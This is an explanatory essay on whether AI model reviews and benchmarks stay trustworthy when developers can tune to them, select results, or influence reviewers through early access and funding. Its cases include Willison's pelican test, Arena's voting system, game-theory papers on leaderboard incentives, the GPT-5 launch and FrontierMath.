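# Whether reviews and benchmarks of AI models can be trusted when the results can influence the evaluator

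## How a reviewer of AI models becomes a benchmark

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the user's request. Developers, the companies and laboratories that make these models, release new ones every few weeks. A model is released when outsiders can first use it, through a chat site, a paid connection for programmers, or a file they can download and run. The developer usually publishes a table of benchmark scores the same day. A benchmark is a fixed task or set of tasks for comparing AI models, and a score is a model's result on it, such as the percentage of a few hundred programming problems it solved. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts.

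Buyers of AI models want latent quality, meaning how good a model is at the work that a test is meant to represent, and they use the test score as a stand-in for it. The evaluator, which produces the score or verdict, may be one person, a voting crowd, an organisation or another AI model. A reviewer is a person who publishes judgements of new models for a wide readership.

The pace of releases explains much of the reviewers' influence. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web-programming toolkit Django, is among the most widely read of them. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, a keynote at a San Francisco conference in June 2025, he counted 30 significant model releases in six months. He had planned to cover a whole year, but narrowed the talk because so much had happened. By his count in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), the "best"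 model changed five times between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November 2025 alone. A firm choosing a supplier, or a journalist with a deadline, cannot test models that quickly, and the developer's own benchmark table comes from the company selling the model. They can turn instead to a reviewer who tried the model the afternoon it was released and shows what it produced.

### A pelican on a bicycle

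On 25 October 2024, Willison (2024) announced his own benchmark in *Pelicans on a bicycle*. He gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and posted the drawings.

SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a file format that stores a picture as written instructions, such as to draw a circle of a given radius at given coordinates and fill it orange. A web browser follows these instructions to display the picture. A model that produces only text can therefore draw, but it has to specify the position of every shape in numbers.

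Willison chose the task because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that the web had no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles that developers could have included in their training data. In the 2025 talk he added that the task is hard, because most people cannot draw a bicycle frame from memory, pelicans are also difficult to draw, and a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle. One of the first results, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consisted of two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird and a banana-shaped beak. Readers need no expertise to see what is wrong with that drawing, which probably contributed as much to the test's popularity as either of his reasons for choosing it.

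Developers then noticed the test. On 20 May 2025, Willison (2025) spotted a pelican on a bicycle, shown briefly in the keynote of Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference. Alexander Chen had written the code for the animation with help from Google's Gemini model, so it was a reference to the test rather than an answer to the prompt. About two weeks later, Willison closed his own keynote with the clip and joked that he would have to switch to something else.

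By 20 November 2026 Willison had filed 161 posts under the pelican's tag. In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean had put out a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and an ostrich on roller skates. A pelican also appeared in OpenAI's September video introducing its GPT-6 Astra model to developers, and another rode around Google's campus in a game that Google used to show off Gemini 4. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, examined an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle as a bonus in one of their studies and credited Willison, which he was pleased to point out. Fraudsters seem to use the prompt too. Claire Vo, who runs an AI writing service, saw it among the requests of people abusing her free trials, and Willison guesses that they use the drawing to work out which model they have reached.

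Willison's prompt became a benchmark mostly because he kept using it. Since the prompt stayed the same, readers could compare a drawing from 2024 with one from 2026 and see the change, which is what makes a benchmark useful. The unchanged prompt also gives developers a fixed target with a large audience. SVG pelicans on bicycles are now all over the web, largely because of Willison, so the second of his original reasons for choosing the prompt no longer holds.

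By mid-2025 Willison had about 30 drawings and did not want to rank them himself, so he used a model judge, an AI model that scores the outputs of other models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini chose the better pelican in each of 500 pairs and gave its reasons, for a total of 18 cents. Willison turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, which the best-known crowd ranking of AI models also used at first. He admitted that he had saved money on the judge and that a better one might do better. Any judge, human or machine, will sometimes produce a false positive, in this case by accepting a poor drawing as a good one.

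### Arena, or the crowd as reviewer

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in the spring of 2023. In its launch post, Arena explained that it is very hard for a program to grade answers to open-ended questions, so people have to compare them. It reported 4,700 valid votes from the first week. About two years later, Arena had evaluated over 400 models and raised $100 million, and was becoming a company.

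Arena uses blind comparisons, in which people judge outputs without knowing which model made them. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if the visitor cast them while the names were hidden.

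The site turns the votes into one number per model. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the expected chance that A wins a vote against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 0.64, so the leader wins about 64% of votes. A 200-point lead gives 76%, according to notes on the chess system from the University at Buffalo, and equal scores give 50%. The code from Arena's notebook in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) uses a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1,000, and LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes this scaling as purely cosmetic.

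At first Arena updated scores after every vote, as chess federations do after every game:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E_A is the chance of winning from the formula above, and K sets how far one vote can move a score. A 64% favourite gains 0.36 × K by winning and loses 0.64 × K by losing. Recent votes count most, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most released models don't change. In December 2023 the group then running the site therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained. This model keeps the same win formula but uses all the votes at once to find the scores that make the recorded results most probable. The order of the votes no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

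The new method also gave better margins of error, which are wider for models with few votes. The number of votes affects statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose voters prefer one model to another 57% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points. A hundred votes between the two would establish that preference, at the usual 5% threshold, only about one time in four. A thousand votes would almost always establish it, while comparing one pelican with another provides far less evidence than even a hundred votes.

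Even when a model has many votes, it can be unclear what they measure. When LMSYS separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one model, the older version was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but the site had retired it months before, so the two versions had been compared with different models, and the voters and their prompts might also have changed. LMSYS listed all three explanations and put the older version back online to collect new votes.

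Arena has no equivalent of the pelican prompt. LMArena counts about 70% of each month's prompts as new and concludes that no developer can plan for them. This is a fair answer to concerns about memorisation, but a weaker one to the concern that developers will study what voters like, because voters' tastes change more slowly than their questions. Developers have good reason to study those tastes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, estimated that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores, though he gave no supporting figures.

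### How results come to influence the judge

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Developers have reason to target both the pelican and the Arena score, since both are public and many people watch them.

A rising score is not itself evidence of manipulation, because general improvement also raises scores. Models have become much better at writing code and following instructions, and a model that improves at both should draw a better pelican even if nobody at the developer has thought about pelicans. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, called the drawings of October 2024 junk and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro good enough to use. He found that for most of that time, the quality of the pelicans tracked the general usefulness of the models. An odd result is not itself evidence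 of manipulation either. In April 2026 a 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba, running on Willison's laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. He very much doubted that Alibaba's model was the more useful of the two, but he also doubted that Alibaba had cheated.

A result can push a judgement away from latent quality in four ways. One is tuning to the test, in which the developer improves a model on a known test by more than its general ability improves. For example, a laboratory might commission a thousand good SVG pelicans and add them to its training data. The next model would draw pelicans well but be much the same at everything else. A held-out prompt, which the evaluator keeps from developers until after judging the model, guards against this. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) expects to catch any cheating by asking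 for other animals on other vehicles. Real cases are less clear-cut. Willison knows of only one developer, Google, whose staff have worked specifically on SVG drawing. That work improves the model for readers who want SVG drawings, but it inflates the result for readers who take the pelican as a sign of general ability, even if nobody intended it to.

Selection requires no change to the model, because the developer chooses what the evaluator sees. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the one that had reached the top of Arena's leaderboard was different from the one the public could use. A developer can also submit several versions for private testing and release whichever scores best.

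The output itself may also persuade the judge through qualities that have little to do with the work. Willison noted in his account of the Arena dispute that answers with bulleted lists, and answers of a particular length, tend to win more votes. When he followed up the Alibaba result by asking both models for a flamingo on a unicycle, he chose Alibaba's partly because its code contained a cheerful remark about sunglasses that didn't appear in the picture. He was more or less joking, and he told his readers what had swayed him, which most judges don't do and many couldn't.

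The last way evaluators can be influenced is through their own interests, when access, money or attention biases their judgement. Arena says it supports itself by selling evaluations to customers that include model laboratories, so some of the companies it ranks are also potential customers. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that any score has changed. A lone reviewer may be tempted by early access to an unreleased model, or just by the pleasure of seeing their joke in a keynote. Hiding model names during voting helps, because voters cannot favour a developer they cannot identify. However, it does not stop bulleted lists in the answers from influencing voters, or limit what the organisation running the votes may sell.

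## What a developer gains by tuning to a reviewer's test

Evaluators rarely see what a developer trained a model on, but they can estimate how tempting their test is. Suppose that tuning to the test costs the developer C, and that outsiders discover it with probability p. If nobody notices, the developer gains G in sales, investment or publicity. If someone exposes the tuning, the developer forfeits that gain and also loses L, mainly through damage to its reputation. It pays C in both cases, so on average tuning pays when

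(1 − p)G − pL − C > 0

This rearranges to p < (G − C) / (G + L). With G = 10, L = 50 and C = 1, the break-even probability is 9/60, or 0.15. A developer that faces a 5% chance of exposure gains 6 units on average, while one that faces a 30% chance loses 9. Although the loss from exposure in this example is five times the gain from successful tuning, a detection rate below 15% does not deter tuning.

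Fame and high stakes mostly raise G. Doubling it to 20 raises the break-even point from 15% to 27%. A famous test also attracts more people who look for signs of tuning, which raises p, so fame can also discourage tuning. Leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes, though better models would probably sell more even if nobody ranked them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers that value first place on several overlapping leaderboards, such as one for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model with no chance of leading overall may still be worth entering if it could win one of the smaller leaderboards.

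The loss L depends on what the developer did. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call training on the test's own questions wrongful, but say that adding training data relevant to the kind of task is not a malpractice. Both can distort a comparison between models, but a developer that trained on a wide range of SVG drawings can admit it without embarrassment, as Google's staff more or less have. If L is zero and the other figures stay the same, tuning is worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeds 90%.

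The cost C includes lost latent quality as well as the bill for training. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models, then deliberately continued training some of them on a mix that was half benchmark test data. These versions reached competitive scores, even on benchmarks left out of that last stage, but their writing got moderately worse. Raising the share of test data to 75% still gave them only a modest lead over comparable open models. A developer that tunes this crudely therefore loses some latent quality and may gain less than it hoped. Godey and colleagues also found that the automatic filters developers use to pick good web text tend to score leaked test questions very highly. A developer can therefore train on a test without having decided to, and calculations about deterrence don't apply in that case.

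For benchmarks made of many tasks, C also depends on how many tasks a developer has to train on to rank first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a task resembles bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the cheapest set of tasks to bribe. This gives limited protection against rigging, because the developer only needs a set it can afford.

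### A blogger's prompt compared with Arena

A laboratory could tune a model to the pelican prompt very cheaply, since all the drawings it needs would cost less than an ordinary day's computing. But it would gain at most a good picture on a popular blog, and a request for another animal would expose narrow tuning. Tuning to the tastes of Arena's many voters is expensive, but first place may be worth far more. Such tuning is also hard to expose, because friendly, well-formatted answers look like good service.

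As an invented example, let L be 20 for both tests. If the pelican has G = 1 and C = 0.1, the break-even probability is 0.9/21, or about 4%, so even a slight risk of being caught would deter tuning. If Arena has G = 100 and C = 10, the break-even probability is 90/120, or 75%. On these assumptions, much of the pelican's protection comes from how little a developer gains by tuning to it. Its appearances in launch videos suggest that G has grown since 2024, but nobody has measured by how much.

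The calculation leaves out competition between developers. On a leaderboard, the value of an extra point depends on competitors' scores, and those competitors may also be tuning to the test.

### The leaderboard as a game

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse this competition with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In their game, a benchmark designer first announces how it will test the models. After seeing the announcement, the developers simultaneously choose how much extra training to do for that benchmark.

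Each model i has a latent quality θ_i, which the game treats as a single fixed number. The developers know each other's values and the designer does not. If a developer adds an amount of benchmark-specific training e_i, its model scores v(θ_i, e_i), and the developer's payoff is

U_i = R_rank − c(e_i)

where R_rank is the reward for the rank that the score earns and c is the cost of the training. The designer wants the ranking by score to match the ranking by θ.

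Since θ is fixed, developers in this game cannot respond to competition by building a better model. Real developers divide their money between general improvement and gains on particular tests, a choice the game leaves out. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies a related problem in which developers spread costly investment over several capabilities, and examines whether a shared leaderboard makes their models more alike.

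A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own, so a competition would naturally settle there. Chen and colleagues prove that the leaderboard game often has none. For example, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and developer B, slightly behind A, can overtake by spending 1 on tuning. If neither tunes, B receives 2. By tuning, B would take first place and receive 9 after its spending, so it tunes. A then has good reason to spend a little and retake the lead, which leaves B back in second place with nothing gained from its spending. If B stops spending, A no longer needs to defend its lead and stops too, and B can overtake again.

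The general proof works upwards from the bottom of the table. In an equilibrium the last-placed developer would spend nothing, because it has no rank to lose. The developer above it is then safe without spending anything, and so is the next one up. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one where nobody tunes, and it breaks down if at least one developer can overtake the model directly above it for less than the extra reward. In symbols, no equilibrium exists if

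c(e_r) < R_(r−1) − R_r

for some rank r, where e_r is the training that the model in that rank needs to overtake its neighbour. Large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks make this more likely, as do scores that lie close together. Close scores are common on old benchmarks where all the leading models do well, and on very hard ones where all of them do badly. (A couple of sentences in the paper give the condition on rewards the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof are clear.)

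The abstract's claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium is stronger than this theorem, because Chen and colleagues did not measure what ranks are worth to real developers or what it costs them to overtake a rival. Their definition also covers only equilibria in which each developer chooses a fixed level of effort, so the theorem doesn't rule out one in which developers choose their effort partly at random. When a fixed-effort equilibrium does exist, the scores follow latent quality, apart from ties. The greater danger is therefore a ranking that keeps changing, rather than one that settles in the wrong order, and a model's place on a given day partly reflects who tuned most recently.

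### Tune-before-test

The remedy they study is to let everybody prepare, by the same amount. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, had already tried the idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, because benchmarks that were supposed to measure similar skills kept ranking models differently. Under tune-before-test, as Chen and colleagues call it, the evaluator does the following:

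1. It sets aside examples of the benchmark's task for training, separate from the questions it will use for the test.
2. It obtains each model in a form that it can train further.
3. It trains every model on the same examples for the same number of steps.
4. It tests the trained models and ranks them by their new scores.

In the game, the designer adds the same amount Δ to everyone's training, so the score becomes v(θ_i, Δ + e_i). This is a bit like giving all the candidates in an exam the same revision course. Those who had already revised gain little and those who had not catch up, so the remaining differences in their scores reflect ability more closely.

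The course changes incentives through diminishing returns. Each further point takes more training after it, so overtaking a neighbour costs more. Once Δ is large enough that every such move costs at least as much as it earns, no developer gains by tuning further. The game's only equilibrium is then one in which nobody does, and the ranking matches latent quality.

This result assumes that better models score higher than worse ones after equal training, and that extra training helps less and less until scores level off. It also assumes that the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. The total cost of training must never fall as the amount grows, and each additional unit must cost at least as much as the last. The game leaves out noise in scores and uncertainty about competitors, and it never breaks ties in favour of the weaker model.

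To check the assumptions about scores, Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on each of nine benchmarks for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step. They used model size as a stand-in for latent quality. The assumptions mostly held, with a few anomalies. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, 18 extra training steps could change the ranking when the evaluator gave the models no training. If the evaluator first gave every model the same 3,000 steps of training, changing the ranking would take 384,668 extra steps.

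The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. The second number comes from extending a fitted curve to about 128 times the length of the longest training run in the experiment. The five models also belong to one family and had roughly the same earlier preparation, whereas real leaderboards compare models that different companies trained in different and mostly undisclosed ways.

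The evaluator may need far fewer than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues suppose that a developer would be willing to train for up to 1,000 steps to move up one rank, and estimate that about four steps of common training would deter overtaking even for the hardest pair of models. By the same formula, if the developer were willing to train for a thousand times as many steps, about 40 steps of common training would be enough. However, both estimates depend on the same fitted curves, and the 1,000-step figure is an assumption.

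A reviewer of closed models usually can't carry out the second step of the procedure, because the developers sell access to the answers but don't release the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even when a developer offers to fine-tune its model for customers, it controls the method, so the reviewer cannot be sure that two companies' models received equal treatment. The procedure is also poorly suited to a test with a single prompt, since somebody would first have to supply a training set of good pelican drawings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data and brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together, but the evaluator still has to be able to train the models.

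One reason not to use Zhang and colleagues' method, even when it is possible, is that most buyers use a model as it arrives. The method shows what a model could achieve after adaptation, which should matter to a firm that plans to train an open model on its own documents. Someone choosing an office chatbot mostly needs to know how the model performs as released, and Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging that.

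### Gaining by revealing less

Reviewers who cannot retrain models can still decide how much to tell developers about the test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies that decision using a different game, between one developer and one evaluator. The developer makes real improvements on the tested tasks but neglects everything else.

The game contains a finite set of tasks, each weighted by how much it matters to society. The evaluator and the developer each know about some of the tasks, and the developer may know about more. First the evaluator announces how it will select tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds a model to get the best score it can. Finally the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the result. The evaluator wants good performance across all the tasks, including those it doesn't know about.

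If it publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything outside the list. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list that leaves something out, there are circumstances in which the model with the best score is not the best for society. (It may be in other circumstances, for instance if the missing tasks need the same skills as the listed ones.)

Now suppose the reviewer keeps its list of tasks secret and scores the model on one drawn at random. The list might include programming and drawing but not translation. If the developer doesn't know this and thinks all three are equally likely to come up, its best plan is to maximise the model's average score across the three, which gives it a reason to improve translation even though the reviewer has no test for it.

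How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator's shortfall, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ is the true importance of each task and π is the developer's belief about which task it will face. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two agree completely to 1 when they have nothing in common. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. On a scale where B is 100 points, a distance of 0.05 guarantees a shortfall of no more than 20 points. From 0.25 upwards the guarantee rules nothing out, because the limit is at least 100 points, the largest possible shortfall. Randomising therefore has strong support only where developers have a roughly accurate idea of what matters and think the evaluator shares it, which is hardly the case when a reviewer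 has asked for the same pelican since 2024.

Secrecy also weakens with each round, because the developer sees more of the evaluator's interests. A score from one random task is very noisy, and using k tasks cuts its variance to roughly 1/k, but it also reveals more per round. With 400 tasks in total and eight in each round, a developer that started with perfectly balanced beliefs could leave a shortfall of up to 36% of B after five rounds. After 17 rounds, the formula no longer guarantees anything.

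New questions, such as Arena's, don't stop a developer from tuning to the test if they come from the same mix of subjects, because the developer learns the mix. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep shifting its tests towards whatever it has been neglecting, which it can identify from user complaints or reviews of its own coverage. The faster it shifts them, the more it can safely reveal.

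They tested these predictions in a simulation. They extracted eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks from the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which together required four of the eight skills. Under random testing, a simulated developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result. It did not come close when the evaluator published a list of tasks, however long the list was. In the repeated version, the shortfall kept growing if the evaluator never adjusted its tests, but rose and then fell if the evaluator adjusted them.

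The skills in this simulation come from real data, but the developer follows the model's rules by construction, so the experiment cannot show whether actual companies broaden their training when a reviewer reveals less about its test. In reality, several developers compete, and their beliefs are hard to measure. Finding new tasks is also slow. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Hidden tests are harder for outsiders to audit, so readers have to trust the reviewer more. Even so, an individual blogger can withhold some prompts, but usually can't run tune-before-test.

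### The benchmarks that developers choose to show

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to publish, which takes less effort than tuning. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. Of the 231 different benchmarks highlighted, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

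Two model announcements often have few results in common, and developers label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had also wholly or partly made 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models.

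A developer can make a model look better without any tuning by choosing which benchmark results to report. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 benchmarks, and luck decides which scores higher on each. Each developer can expect about ten wins, and if each reports only its wins, both announcements will show a model that beats its rival every time. There is little to deter a developer from doing this. Nobody expects an announcement to list every test the developer ran, so there is little to detect and the developer has little to lose.

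The data do not show that any developer did this. Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks appeared but could not see results that developers left out. They also did not look for signs of training on test questions, so the 63.2% is not an estimate of cheating. Some of the variety must have innocent causes, since a model for speech needs different tests from a model for programming, and new abilities need new benchmarks. The study also excludes model cards, the longer technical documents where developers may report further results.

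Its evidence on how developers respond to criticism is more direct. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after that report. If a published finding of faulty answers does so little to reduce a benchmark's popularity, developers probably don't expect highlighting a weak one to do them much harm.

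When an independent reviewer gives every new model the same test and publishes the results, a developer cannot leave out the bad ones. To do better, it can only improve the model or tune it to the test, and tuning may take much less work when the prompt is public.

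## Getting access and funding without owing a good review

Before a model is released, even independent reviewers can get it only from the developer. To publish on launch day, a reviewer has to accept an early account, usually free and on the developer's terms. Even if the developer doesn't ask for praise, the reviewer has a reason to be favorable, because they would like to be invited again.

The terms often include an embargo, which bars reviewers from publishing before a set time, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what they see secret. Embargoes give reviewers time to test the model because they don't have to race each other to publish. But they also let the developer fill launch day with reviews by people it chose, before anyone else has had time to test the model.

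Suppose that publishing on launch day brings a reviewer 50,000 extra readers, and that the developer will launch six models over the next year. If a harsh review lowers the chance of each invitation from 90% to 70%, the reviewer loses an average of 0.2 × 50,000 × 6 = 60,000 readers. These figures are invented, and a harsh review may itself attract readers. But a reviewer can calculate or vaguely sense such a loss without any threat from the developer, and may fear it even when the developer doesn't mind criticism.

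Other benefits can also bias a review. A reviewer with free credits may not notice that a model is too expensive for everyday use. Someone who praises a model in a launch video will find it awkward to change their mind a week later. Sponsorship or investment from a developer has a longer-lasting influence because it also funds future reviews. Reviewers who build their own products on a model benefit when customers think well of it.

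Some of the temptation comes from the reviewer's own test. A startling pelican drawing attracts more readers than a dull one, and each appearance in a keynote makes the test's inventor better known, which gives him a reason to keep running the test and to defend it. In *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, Willison (2025) joked that his long-term plan was to trick several AI labs into spending vast resources on cheating at the test until one of them gave him a great pelican.

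Reviewers are also rewarded for publishing first, which favors those who have tested the least. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* called release day the worst day to review a model, because reviewers can't yet know enough about it.

### What Willison accepts

Willison says in *About me* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google's Gemini team often let him try products before release, frequently under an NDA or embargo, and often give him free credits and invite him to events. The only payment he has taken from a company that sells language models was from OpenAI, for his time at a preview of GPT-5. He also does consulting and training for various companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest in the relevant post.

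Since February 2026, Willison has sold a weekly sponsor's banner on his blog and a message at the top of his newsletter. He says he will not write content in exchange for sponsorship, and that his credibility as an independent voice is a key reason he has an audience. The need to keep that credibility is a plausible restraint, because a reviewer who loses readers' trust also loses the audience sponsors pay to reach. It works only if readers can find out about conflicts of interest, which he has made fairly easy.

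Willison also makes disclosures in individual posts. In October 2025 NVIDIA sent him a preview unit of its DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. He said readers could call the result his first sponsored post, but that NVIDIA had paid him no cash and asked only for an embargo date. In the headline, he praised the hardware but warned that the software around it was at an early stage. A month earlier Microsoft had paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners for an event in Seattle, where he saw a preview of GitHub's new programming tool. He called the tool competent but complained that it lacked features its competitors had.

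Willison had access to Gemini 3 Pro for a few days before Google released it in November 2025. In his review he repeated Google's own benchmark scores, adding that he was waiting for independent confirmation but had no reason to think them inaccurate. He also gave the model a three-and-a-half-hour recording of a city council meeting. Its transcript showed the mayor closing the meeting after 1 hour and 4 minutes, but he actually closed it after 3 hours and 31 minutes. Willison reported the error and said he was disappointed.

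Early access did not stop him from reporting faults, but it may still have softened his judgement. Nobody can tell from his posts whether it did, because there is no review of the same model that he wrote without early access. Conflicts of interest usually leave outsiders in this position, since they can't see what verdict the reviewer would have given without the gift.

### The people who had GPT-5 early

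OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) disclosed that day that the company had invited five developers to its headquarters a couple of weeks earlier. They were Willison, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang (known as swyx) and Claire Vo. Willison had to sign an NDA and a waiver for the video. The five were paid for their time and spent a couple of hours trying the models while a professional crew filmed them. OpenAI used the footage in its launch film, in which Willison mostly talked about pelicans.

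Their reviews were favourable. After two weeks of use, Willison called GPT-5 his new favourite model, though not a dramatic departure from earlier ones. Hylak and Wang gave much stronger praise in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, published on launch day. They called it a significant leap towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas) and unequivocally the best coding model in the world, but said it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model.

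Hylak described himself in that review as an early-access partner of OpenAI. His company, Raindrop, monitors AI products. On the morning of the launch, it began giving some customers an agent that, he wrote, no earlier model had been reliable enough to run. Trying the model on work that mattered to him gave him unusually good evidence about it, but he also had a product to sell whose reputation depended partly on GPT-5's.

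Many ordinary users were unimpressed. Zvi, a blogger who reviews most major models, collected reactions in *GPT-5s Are Alive* and judged GPT-5 good but not great and its launch botched. He also quotes Hylak, who soon after the release had narrowed his praise to the version sold to programmers, which he still thought was fantastic with the right harness. Hylak now thought the version in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat site, was really bad.

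Browne's case is less clear. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he had loved the model, viewers accused him of being a shill, and he posted a follow-up video saying that the released GPT-5 was not the one he had tested. He denied that his involvement with OpenAI had affected him. The blogger thought Browne was sincere but doubted that he was right, because attending other companies' launch events had raised the blogger's own excitement. This is weak evidence of influence, since it is one person's reading of another's video.

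A competing explanation is that the reviewers who praised GPT-5 and the users who complained about it were both honest but were using different models. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models with an automatic switch that chose which one answered. The day after launch, Willison (2025) passed on an update from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the switch had been broken for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem much dumber. Reviewers who chose the strong model by hand, or reached it through programming tools, would have avoided the problem.

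But the fault was visible before launch. Ethan Mollick, a professor who also had early access, describes in One Useful Thing's *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff* how he repeatedly asked for an SVG of an otter using a laptop on a plane. About two-thirds of the time, GPT-5 treated this as an easy request and immediately produced a poor drawing. He told readers about the switch and still called the model a big deal. Mollick says he takes no money from AI laboratories, has no agreements with them besides NDAs, and doesn't show them his posts in advance.

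Even if early access didn't sway any reviewer, the choice of reviewers could have made the early coverage too favourable. Suppose 20 honest reviewers would give a new model an average score of 6 out of 10, but the five most enthusiastic would average 8. If the developer invites only those five, the launch-day average is 8. It can guess who they are from their past reviews. Zvi noted that the economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access to GPT-5 and liked it very much, had also been a big supporter of OpenAI's previous two reasoning models. Readers can't detect this kind of selection from the disclosure of a free account, because they would need to know whom the developer left out.

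The GPT-5 episode therefore involved documented conflicts of interest but no proven case of influence. Readers can still find out which version a reviewer used and wait a week for opinions from people the developer did not choose.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its funder. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

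Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions to all but a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It requested that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch blamed itself for this because the contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

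A company can own a test without training on it. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* set out the complaint, and a reply on Epoch's behalf in the comments said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the materials for training. Another commenter told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not trained on the problems or anything derived from them, and had not used them to guide the development of o3.

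Nobody has produced evidence against that denial, but outsiders had little means of checking it. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using the problems to choose between two versions of a model or to adjust the harness. When Epoch ran the released o3 itself in April 2025, the model solved only about 10%. The lower score may have an innocent explanation. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more computing power, and that the two tests drew on different sets of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December.

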